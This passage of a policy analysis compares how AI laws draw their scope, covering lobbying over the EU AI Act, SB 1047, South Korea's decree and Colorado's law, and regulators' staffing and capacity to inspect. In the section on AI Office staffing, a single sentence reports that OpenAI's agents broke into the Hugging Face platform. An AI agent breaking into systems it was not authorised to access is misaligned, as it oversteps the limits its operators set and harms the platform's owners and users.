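High-impact status depends on the sector and the use. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the sectors include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, transport, public services and schools. Covered uses include recruitment, loan screening and biometrics in criminal investigations. The decree specifies the criteria for high-impact AI, what companies must disclose and what an impact assessment should contain, according to The Asia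 Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*.

A company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. This gives the company an answer it can rely on, which the EU's Article 6(3) filter does not. But the process helps only with companies that ask, and a company that would rather not know has little reason to ask.

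South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT took comments on its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days later it announced that it would keep the text largely unchanged, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). It rejected calls to suspend the law's duties but promised to suspend fines. The draft had already set the grace period for fines at a minimum of one year.

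The grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, reports that the ministry is generally deferring fact-finding investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that practical guidelines on high-impact AI came out the day the law took effect, which gives companies some excuse for early mistakes.

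IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article written before the law took effect, accuses the government of delaying the law's consequences and minimising its reach. It quotes the ministry as wanting an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That fairly describes the fines for most companies, but the exception for serious harm still lets the ministry act in the worst cases. The delay in investigations may matter more, because nobody will be looking for problems such as a biased loan-screening program, which can harm many people without causing a death or an obvious scandal.

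### List, verb or date

Colorado's legislators changed the list of covered uses, the wording on how much a tool must influence a decision, the exemptions and the effective date. California's agency narrowed its rules mainly through that kind of wording, while South Korea's ministry left the categories largely unchanged and suspended the penalties. South Korea's change is easier to reverse than California's. The grace period could end as early as January 2027, and the ministry could then fine a company without changing the law. California's agency would have to write new rules to again cover tools that only assist a decision.

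A temporary suspension is easier to defend if officials say when it ends and what it covers. South Korea has done part of this by announcing a minimum period and exceptions. Colorado's Department of Law has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complained that this statement doesn't bind future decisions and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. Rejected applicants also can't tell from the statement whether an ordinary violation will lead to any action.

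Nobody can yet measure how the narrowing affected the people these laws were meant to protect, because the American duties have not begun and South Korea is postponing the investigations that would show how companies behave. Crenshaw also criticised Colorado for not publishing a quantitative estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses.

Colorado's Attorney General must report each year from January 2028 on the number of enforcement actions and on how often companies got a chance to fix a violation first. The requirement expires on 1 January 2030, after two reports. Neither report has to include how many programs the law covers, how many use an exemption or how many people were wrongly turned down. Even if the Attorney General collected those figures, they could not be compared with figures under the wider 2024 law, because Colorado never enforced it.

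## Who lobbies over scope and what they obtain

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected, among other things, to the presumption in Colorado's draft rules about when software influences a decision. Companies often focus on scope because one exemption removes every duty at once. To weaken the EU AI Act's high-risk duties individually, a provider would have to win separate arguments about training data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, none of which it needs to win if its product drops out of Annex III.

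An exemption also benefits a few companies, while many people share the cost. Suppose an exemption saves the provider of a hiring program €300,000, which is within the range the appliedAI Institute cites for first-year compliance, but costs a million applicants an average of €1 each through worse decisions. The applicants together lose more than three times what the provider gains, but the provider can afford a lobbyist, while each applicant loses too little to have much reason to write to a legislator.

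Campaign groups represent some of these people, usually with fewer staff than industry lobbies. In their filings to the European Commission, the software lobby BSA and the bank lobby AFME each reported 50 to 249 employees, while the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis reported fewer than ten.

### OpenAI's white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper on the AI Act to EU officials. Time magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June 2023 (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). OpenAI was worried that models such as GPT-3 would count as high-risk by default because somebody could use them for a high-risk task.

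| What OpenAI asked for | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the provider excludes high-risk uses, checks for misuse and acts against it | Does not make these systems high-risk by default, but puts separate duties on the models |
| Drop a proposed Annex III entry on realistic AI-generated text, audio and video | Leaves the entry out and relies on disclosure duties |
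| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | Has no exception for safety updates as such, but spares some changes that the provider planned and documented in advance |
| Limit the education and employment entries to systems that make decisions | Keeps broader entries, but exempts some minor tasks through the Article 6(3) filter |
| Make it easier to add uses to Annex III and delete them | Lets the Commission do both, subject to demanding tests |

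OpenAI had a good argument for its first request. A Council draft would have exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. A company could therefore have kept its exemption by not looking for misuse. OpenAI's alternative would have rewarded companies for looking, but let them make the first judgment about whether their own safeguards were reasonable. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

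OpenAI's request on employment went further than its supporting example, a fairly harmless program that helps people write job descriptions. OpenAI accepted that a system should be high-risk if an employer relies on it as a primary input for hiring decisions, but its proposed wording covered only systems "intended to make decisions" about who is suitable. A company selling software that ranks applicants and leaves the choice to a recruiter could have argued that this wording did not cover its product.

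Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She meant the entry on generated content, which the Parliament had left out of its June 2023 text. The final Act also omits it. The rest of the record is more mixed.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use. The US government made a similar case in October 2022, arguing that a general-purpose supplier may not know how customers use its system, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). OpenAI's paper may have helped, but European officials would have heard its main argument without it.

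ChatGPT's popularity then moved the law in the other direction. It surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), and the Parliament proposed duties for foundation models that OpenAI had not requested in its white paper. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the separate category. OpenAI later endorsed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

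### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The new duties for foundation models nearly held up the whole AI Act. Talks deadlocked on 10 November 2023 because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for these models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The three governments set out their alternative that month in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

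The three governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. There would be no penalties at first. Governments could add them if developers repeatedly broke the codes, but only after studying the failures. The three governments also opposed dividing foundation models into two tiers.

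The governments lost on the two biggest points, since the Act puts binding duties on models and has an upper tier for systemic risk. They did better on some others. As they had suggested, the Act separates models from the systems built on them, and developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The AI Office also could not fine anyone until a year after the duties began. This resembles the penalty-free start the governments wanted, but it ended on a fixed date, regardless of whether there was evidence of repeated breaches.

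Mistral, a French AI company that started in April 2023, opposed regulating models too. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C, arguing that governments ban malware but do not regulate the language people write it in. The comparison overlooks that a chatbot might teach someone to write malware, which C doesn't do. Anthropic (2024) made a related point in a letter about California's SB 1047, arguing that a laptop manufacturer can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

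Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales", and it has good evidence of their access to policymakers. Mistral had 22 employees, yet it met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after it was founded. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the French government's secretary of state for digital affairs and had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it also argued in its lobbying papers for regulating uses rather than models.

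The evidence of influence is weaker. The founder of another French start-up wrote, after a dinner with President Macron, that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. As quoted, the remark doesn't mention the AI Act. France and Germany also wanted AI companies that could compete with American ones, and might have resisted the Parliament's proposal even if Mistral had never asked them to.

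Both companies were satisfied with the result. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", although it contained the two tiers that the three governments had opposed. The upper tier's threshold of 10^25 FLOP helps explain their satisfaction. It was reportedly a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, which the Parliament and the Commission had backed (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). Corporate Europe Observatory believed that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold in early 2024, while other estimates put the number of models at four. On either estimate, Mistral had little to fear from the upper tier at the time.

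That advantage did not last, because by mid-2025 Epoch AI had put two Mistral models above the threshold. France was by then asking for a higher one. A company that wins an exemption through a fixed threshold may have to lobby again once it grows.

### The campaign over SB 1047

The dispute over California's SB 1047 is easier to follow because Anthropic sent legislators an itemised list of requested changes on 23 July 2024. It refused to support the bill as written but promised its support if legislators made every change. The bill came out of committee in August with some of the changes.

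| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| Before any harm occurs, act only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed early enforcement, but let the Attorney General seek court orders over the whole bill |
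| Let a state agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Gave a board and an agency power to change the definition each year |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the changes cost $10 million or 10% of the original, whichever is greater | Used $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Kept the shorter period |

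Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives $10 million as the most a company could have spent modifying a model under the bill without becoming responsible for a new one. Anthropic's proposal would have set the same limit for a model that cost $100 million, but a higher one for more expensive models. For a model that cost $1 billion, the limit would have been $100 million under Anthropic's version and still $10 million under the bill.

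In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic called the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original. It wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but it was still worried about several provisions. A year later, SB 53 granted one of the refused requests by normally giving developers 15 days to report a critical incident.

Others wanted the bill to fail. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that it would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also opposed the bill, acknowledging the August amendments but still seeing "substantial problems" with its basic design.

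Newsom's veto gave these opponents what they wanted. But his main objection in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill overlooked dangerous small models. That is an argument for covering more models, which Andreessen Horowitz is unlikely to have welcomed. Newsom may have believed it, or he may have wanted a reason that sounded better than yielding to the industry. We can't tell which from the letters. They are better evidence about the August amendments, because legislators made several specific changes within weeks of Anthropic asking for them.

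### Submissions on the EU's list and guidelines

In the EU's 2025 and 2026 consultations, companies asked for less coverage and campaign groups asked for more. The four submissions below address different measures, including the systemic-risk threshold and the wording of the high-risk guidelines.

| Submission | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper in the German lobby register, 2025 | Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP before August 2025 | The threshold is still 10^25 |
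| AFME, July 2025 | Add no uses to Annex III yet | The Commission added none |
| AFME, July 2025 | Narrow the credit entry to systems that help decide who gets credit | The entry has not changed |
| Homo Digitalis, July 2025 | Add close-range biometric identification and migration forecasting to Annex III | The Commission added neither |
| Homo Digitalis, July 2025 | Ban predictive policing that targets places | The Omnibus added only the two bans on sexual material |
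| BSA, July 2026 | Let contract terms keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class | The draft guidelines accept such terms only if the provider's marketing is consistent with them |
| BSA, July 2026 | Exempt tools that sort applicants by a recruiter's criteria | The draft guidelines treat similar shortlisting tools as high-risk |

The guidelines are still a draft, so BSA may yet obtain some of what it wants.

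The German paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, argued that the 10^25 FLOP threshold now covered less capable models than legislators had intended. The argument served companies with such models, but it was correct. Erben and colleagues recommended the same number that year, but the request failed.

AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) asked to exclude simple statistical techniques but did not seek to remove any listed use. These techniques include fixed logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of an outcome such as default from a few factors. AFME argued that they do not learn or act autonomously and that banking rules already cover their risks. The change could exclude a lot of credit scoring, perhaps including methods like those in the Finnish case behind the original entry.

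Homo Digitalis' *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) based its case on the criteria in Article 7, including how widely authorities are likely to use a system and how vulnerable the affected people are. It argued that police use of close-range identification had already increased racial profiling in stop-and-search. It also pointed out that a wrong migration forecast can leave a country without enough places for asylum seekers. The Parliament had asked for similar additions in 2023 without success, so Homo Digitalis was trying to reopen questions that negotiators had already settled.

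BSA's filing shows how companies can lobby over who carries a duty as well as whether it exists. BSA wants a customer that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task to count as the provider, because the seller may not know about that use. It also wants a transition period in which authorities would not treat honest mistakes about the Article 6(3) filter as evasion.

AFME's members are often those customers. It complained that software vendors refuse to share information for commercial reasons, and asked that general-purpose AI providers supply documentation on training data and bias and give access for audits. If a bank used a general chatbot to assess loan applicants, BSA's approach would make the bank responsible for the resulting system, but without the information AFME wants, the bank might be unable to test whether the chatbot treats applicants fairly. The Act already requires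 suppliers to help providers of high-risk systems through written agreements, but this requirement does not specify exactly what suppliers must disclose.

This conflict goes back at least to 2022, when Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* cited a warning from the organisation ALLAI that excluding general-purpose systems would put the whole burden on the companies using them, many of them small. An exemption can therefore shift the burden from some businesses to others instead of reducing it.

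### Companies that want rules for their rivals

A company may also support a wide scope if it already does what the law would require. Anthropic had a published safety framework in 2024, and in its August letter it complained that some competitors had none and others were vague about theirs. SB 1047 would have required all of them to write one. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, presented SB 53 as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a "level playing field".

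Such support can be both sincere and self-interested, but Anthropic's requests do not look like an attempt to shut out start-ups. The thresholds it accepted covered Anthropic itself and, as it noted in its August letter, largely spared smaller developers. A company trying to burden small competitors would have asked for lower thresholds, whereas Anthropic wanted the state to be able to raise them. Anthropic stood to gain mainly against other large developers, which would have had to pay for precautions it was already taking.

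Being covered by the rules can even be an advantage. An early plan for the EU would have made a code of conduct binding only on major AI providers, mostly American ones. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the French, German and Italian governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European providers and lose them customers. A hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one whose developer has to follow safety rules. So the governments opposed binding only the major providers partly to keep European companies from looking less safe.

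### What the evidence can show about influence

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of the meetings on AI that high-level Commission officials held in 2023 were with corporate interests. This is evidence of whom officials hear from, but not of what the meetings achieved. Companies may get more meetings because they have more lobbyists, or because officials need technical information that only developers have.

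Comparing requests with the final text comes closer to measuring influence, but a match doesn't prove that a request had any. In its filing of 15 July 2026, BSA asked that the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market cover those sold before December 2027. The Omnibus has that effect, but the Parliament had approved it before BSA filed, so this submission can't have caused the match. BSA may have made the same argument earlier, but the filing does not show it.

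The effect of lobbying is especially hard to assess when the request is for no change. AFME asked the Commission not to add uses to Annex III, and the Commission added none, although other respondents had suggested additions. Industry lobbying may have contributed, but many national governments also wanted no changes, and doing nothing was the easiest course even without any lobbying.

A failed request doesn't prove that lobbying had no effect either. A company may ask for more than it expects so that the compromise suits it, as a two-tier law suited Mistral. It may also persuade officials to leave something out before they publish a first draft, and then the published texts will show no change. To deal with these problems, a researcher would need to record what many groups and governments wanted before drafting began, then follow each request through every version. Four well-documented campaigns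 aren't enough evidence, particularly because journalists and campaigners tend to write about the ones that seem to have worked.

Some requests for wider scope have also succeeded. Negotiators kept the registration duty for exempted systems and banned sexual deepfakes. The ban is only weak evidence against the idea that concentrated interests usually win, because it threatened few companies' business. Legislators also added life and health insurers' pricing software to Annex III, which is stronger evidence because insurers are well organised and had money at stake.

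## Whether regulators can enforce the scope they are given

When legislators added insurers' pricing software to Annex III, they also gave some authority another kind of software to check. If that authority's staff stays the same, checking insurers leaves it less time to check employers and lenders. A wider category can therefore protect fewer people than a narrower one, depending on how many companies comply without being inspected.

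### An illustration with 1,000 systems

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a market has 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and the regulator can inspect 100 systems a year. An inspection always reveals any danger, and the provider then fixes it. A wide rule covers 400 systems, including 90 of the dangerous ones. A narrow rule covers 80, including 50 of the dangerous ones.

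Under the wide rule, inspectors who choose at random reach a quarter of the covered systems, so they find a quarter of the dangerous ones:

90 × 100/400 = 22.5

Under the narrow rule, regulators can inspect all 80 covered systems and find the 50 dangerous ones among them, with 20 inspections to spare. They find more than twice as many dangerous systems as they would under the broader rule, even though the narrow rule leaves out half of the dangerous systems.

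Now suppose that half of the dangerous systems under each rule get fixed simply because the law requires it. Under the wide rule, that takes care of 45 systems, and inspectors find a quarter of the other 45:

45 + 45 × 100/400 = 56.25

The total under the narrow rule is still 50, because inspectors would have found those systems anyway. If *v* is the share of dangerous covered systems that providers fix without an inspection, the two rules are equal when

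90*v* + 22.5(1 − *v*) = 50

which gives *v* = 27.5/67.5, or about 41%.

| Fixed without inspection | Wide rule: dangerous systems fixed | Narrow rule: dangerous systems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5 | 50 |
| 25% | 39.4 | 50 |
| 41% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 56.25 | 50 |
| 75% | 73.1 | 50 |

The wide rule also puts duties on 310 harmless systems, compared with 30 under the narrow one, and the table leaves out that cost.

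Voluntary compliance depends partly on inspections. Suppose complying costs a provider €300,000, and one covered system in four is inspected. Ignoring the law is then cheaper unless the fine exceeds €1.2 million. The AI Act's usual maximum is well above that, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000, and a one-in-four chance of paying it amounts to an expected cost of €75,000. The fine gives the start-up little reason to comply, though it may still do so for fear of losing its customers or its place on the market.

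### Choosing what to inspect

Regulators rarely inspect at random. Suppose a quick first check, such as reading vendors' sales pages, flags 70% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones. Under the wide rule, it flags 63 dangerous systems and 62 harmless ones. Inspecting 100 of those 125 finds about 50 dangerous systems, as many as inspectors find under the narrow rule, even if nobody complies voluntarily. A wide rule can therefore work with few inspectors if they have a moderately good way of choosing which systems to inspect. The same check doesn't help under the narrow rule, because inspectors already reach every system it covers.

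Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, would probably begin with priority issues such as safety and security. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wanted it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

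Regulators can also use complaints to choose whom to inspect. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) told Czech companies that their main short-term risk was a complaint, not a random audit. Complaints are a good guide to harms that victims can see, such as a sexual deepfake, but a poor one to hiring software, because a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used any. A regulator that relies on complaints would therefore do well to keep some inspections random. These would also give it a rough estimate of voluntary compliance, which it needs to choose between the two rules in the illustration.

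### The AI Office's staff and its providers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people a few days before the AI Office could begin fining model providers in August 2026. A Commission official told Soares that the whole AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a parliamentary reply that said the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. The counts of 36, 38 and over 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

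The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast, a trade publication, gives the date as 29 August and reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The AI Office has roughly one safety team member for each of these providers, or two staff members if the compliance team is included. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models above the EU compute threshold by the end of 2026 is about right, each member of the safety team would have about two models to supervise.

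For models, the AI Office's position resembles the narrow rule, since it can contact every provider. It is less certain that the Office can examine them properly. It can ask a company by letter how it tests for dangerous abilities, but it would need specialists, computing power and access to the model to repeat those tests.

There is some evidence of voluntary compliance. The European Commission reported that most of the relevant providers had signed its code of practice, and that the AI Office had discussed their risk assessments with them before it could impose fines. Meta did not sign, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Regulators still need staff to check whether the companies that signed keep their commitments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter whose signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on what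 providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify information such as compute use and test results.

### What the Omnibus added to its work

The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first includes systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The second includes systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026.

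The European Union made exceptions to the first group for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Some examples show where the line runs:

| AI system | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| Hiring program that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
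| The same program, sold by the model's developer | AI Office |
| The same program, built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| Safety software for a water network, sold by the model's developer | National authority |

National authorities usually still supervise an employer that uses the hiring program, even when the AI Office supervises the seller. If applicants complain of unfair treatment, one authority may have to investigate the software and another the employer's use of it. A national authority that suspects the seller can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

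The AI Office must handle complaints, serious incidents and systems in these groups that providers have exempted under Article 6(3). It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It also became responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before they go on sale, but approved private bodies will do that work and charge the provider.

The AI Office can also appoint outside auditors and borrow investigators from national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose role is to advise, not inspect. The Office can recover the full cost of its supervision from a company that has broken the rules, but not the cost of inspecting companies that turn out to comply, which may be most of them under a wide rule.

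Much of this work has not started, because the high-risk duties begin only in December 2027. The detailed procedures were still not ready on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) suggested changes to them.

### National authorities

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including those of the start-up in the table. The EU's 27 governments had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not designated its national supervisor.

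A government can also name an office without funding it adequately. It could meet the deadline by giving the job to two officials who already have other work. OPI, summarising a Commission press release, notes that enforcement will depend on governments providing adequate resources as well as naming authorities, but the count of eight measures only whether they have named them.

The delays have already affected the law's scope. The Commission cited governments' delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for proposing the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

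### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act assign enforcement to offices without setting staff numbers, so the offices' headcount can't be compared directly with the AI Office's. California relies on existing bodies. Its Office of Emergency Services receives critical incident reports, and its Attorney General can sue developers. New York's amended law creates a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

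These states probably need fewer enforcement staff than Brussels does, because few developers meet both the compute and the revenue tests, and the main duties are to publish documents and report incidents. An official with no technical training can see that a safety framework is missing, but judging whether one is adequate takes an expert. The laws leave much of that judgment to outsiders who read the published frameworks.

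### How too many reports hide the important ones

Incident reports help a small regulator choose what to inspect, but they become less useful if companies report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) analyses this problem using banks' reports of possible money laundering.

In Takáts's model, a bank can tell roughly how suspicious each transaction is, but the government cannot. The bank reports some transactions, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If the bank fails to report a transaction that later proves to be money laundering, it pays a fine. With no fine, the bank has little reason to look for suspicious transactions. With a moderate fine, it reports the ones it finds suspicious. As the fine rises further, the bank starts to report transactions it considers probably innocent, to be safe. If it reports everything, the government learns no more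 than if it had reported nothing, because the reports no longer show which transactions the bank finds suspicious.

Takáts found American data consistent with this. Banks faced larger fines after the Patriot Act of 2001 and filed more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering fell. The fall could have other causes, since prosecutors had new priorities after the September 11 attacks, but it is still evidence against the idea that more reports automatically lead to more cases. Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage them from filing doubtful ones.

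A similar calculation applies to AI incidents. Suppose a unit can properly study 100 reports a year, and companies send it 100, of which 20 describe something serious. The unit sees all 20. If the companies then start to fear fines and send 1,000 reports, of which 30 are serious, the unit has more information on file but will find only about three serious cases if it picks reports at random.

Software can sort the reports, and a unit that used it well would find many more than three. But the software can't recover what a company knew and didn't write down, for example that its engineers found one incident alarming and the other nine routine. A form that let each company mark only a few incidents as urgent would preserve some of that judgment.

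A wide category adds to the problem by requiring more companies to report, as does a vague definition of "serious incident", which makes each company more cautious. Commenters on CISA's cyber incident rule in the United States feared the same problem. The Commission had a similar problem in its yearly review of Annex III, where many incident records were irrelevant or too brief to classify.

### Whether a wider scope brings more staff

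The illustration kept the number of inspections at 100, but a regulator with more duties can ask for more money. With random inspection and no voluntary compliance, the wide rule would need about 222 inspections to match the narrow one. If legislators paid for that many, the case for the narrow rule would be much weaker. A regulator may also find it easier to get the money once it has the duties and can point to work that nobody is doing.

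The Omnibus is a good test because the Commission had to estimate what the AI Office's new tasks would cost. In its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission asked for the equivalent of 53 full-time staff to handle the wider scope, because current levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

Of the 53 staff requested, 15 would come from elsewhere in the AI Office and only 38 would be in new posts. The Commission planned to pay for the extra staff largely by moving money within its Digital Europe programme, including from AI projects. It had planned for all 53 to be working in 2026, but at the end of July, three days before the new powers began, Soares reported that the 38 posts still depended on the 2027 budget. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already expanding by 38 people, and may have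 treated the request as settled. Forkast reported a surge in hiring in September, so some new staff may have been on the way.

Legislators wrote into the law that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", without overriding the budgetary procedure. The office can cite this wording to support its case in budget talks, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fund a particular number of posts.

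The EU AI Office's staffing record since 2024 is less encouraging. In May 2024, the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people there, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). That December, German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff, only around 30 of them working on the AI Act, and in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) he called for more than 200. By July 2026 the office had 145 staff, roughly the size planned two years earlier, while the number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold had grown from a handful to dozens.

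The two cases may differ because the scope grew in different ways. The Omnibus widened the AI Office's role through a legislative proposal, to which the Commission had to attach a staffing estimate. Nobody had to estimate staffing when larger training runs put more models above a fixed threshold. Regulators are more likely to get money for a wider scope when the change requires a vote.

Funding also affects enforcement. The EU gave national authorities their duties, but national governments fund them, and most of those governments had not notified a contact point seven months after the deadline. In Colorado, state bodies disagreed about whether the 2024 AI law required extra staff, because they read its scope differently.

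Money doesn't guarantee staff either. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with, and found that at least two people had left the office for the institute. A regulator that competes with AI companies for the same engineers will find hiring even harder.

Criticism of the AI Office grew in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Voss saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times, summarised in the same newsletter, found that limited staff and money had hampered the AI Act. It also identified a problem that more staff would not solve. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the AI Office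 could act on the break-in.

The organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than four times the 36 who were evaluating models in July. A staff of 160 could look closely at the 15 or so most advanced new models each year but not at every model above 10^25 FLOP, so whether it would be enough depends on the compute threshold. If the Commission reviewed the threshold and the staffing together, it would have to either raise the threshold or ask for enough people to enforce it.

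## What over- and under-inclusive scope does to safety

A larger staff would let the AI Office examine more models, but this prevents harm only if those models include the dangerous ones. Judging a risk category by its results requires comparing the harm that occurs with the harm that would have occurred under a wider or narrower category, and nobody can yet do this well for AI laws.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

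Most of the duties are too new to show how their scope affects safety. The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's replacement law do not apply yet, and South Korea is putting off most investigations. Some paperwork that could supply evidence is also unfinished. Uuk reports that the European Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the assessment that certain organisations must complete before using an Annex III system.

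Where a law aims to prevent catastrophes, even ten years of results might reveal little. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI disaster is 2% under a narrow category and 1% under a wide one. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then

0.98^10 ≈ 82% under the narrow category, and

0.99^10 ≈ 90% under the wide one.

A quiet decade is likely either way, although the wide category halves the danger.

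Smaller harms, such as unfair rejections by hiring software, happen often enough to be counted, but the victims may not know that software was involved. Companies do know what they spend on compliance, so legislators tend to hear more about the costs of covering too much than about the harm from covering too little.

Scope also rarely changes alone. Colorado shortened its list of decisions and rewrote its test of influence and its duties in the same law, so if complaints later fell, nobody could confidently attribute the fall to the shorter list.

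### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has an enforcement record because the city has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. An employer can use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each race or gender group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

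The law defines the technology broadly, including statistical modelling and data analytics as well as machine learning. But it covers a tool only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules interpret narrowly. The employer has to rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule a human conclusion. A recruiter who gives equal weight to a software score and an interview therefore seems to fall outside the law. Colorado's new law would cover the same software if the score affected the result.

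*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the New York law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits published in the first six months. That is very few for a city of New York's size, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no published audit may be violating the law, using software in a way the law doesn't cover, or using none at all. Wright and colleagues (2024) called this problem "null compliance."

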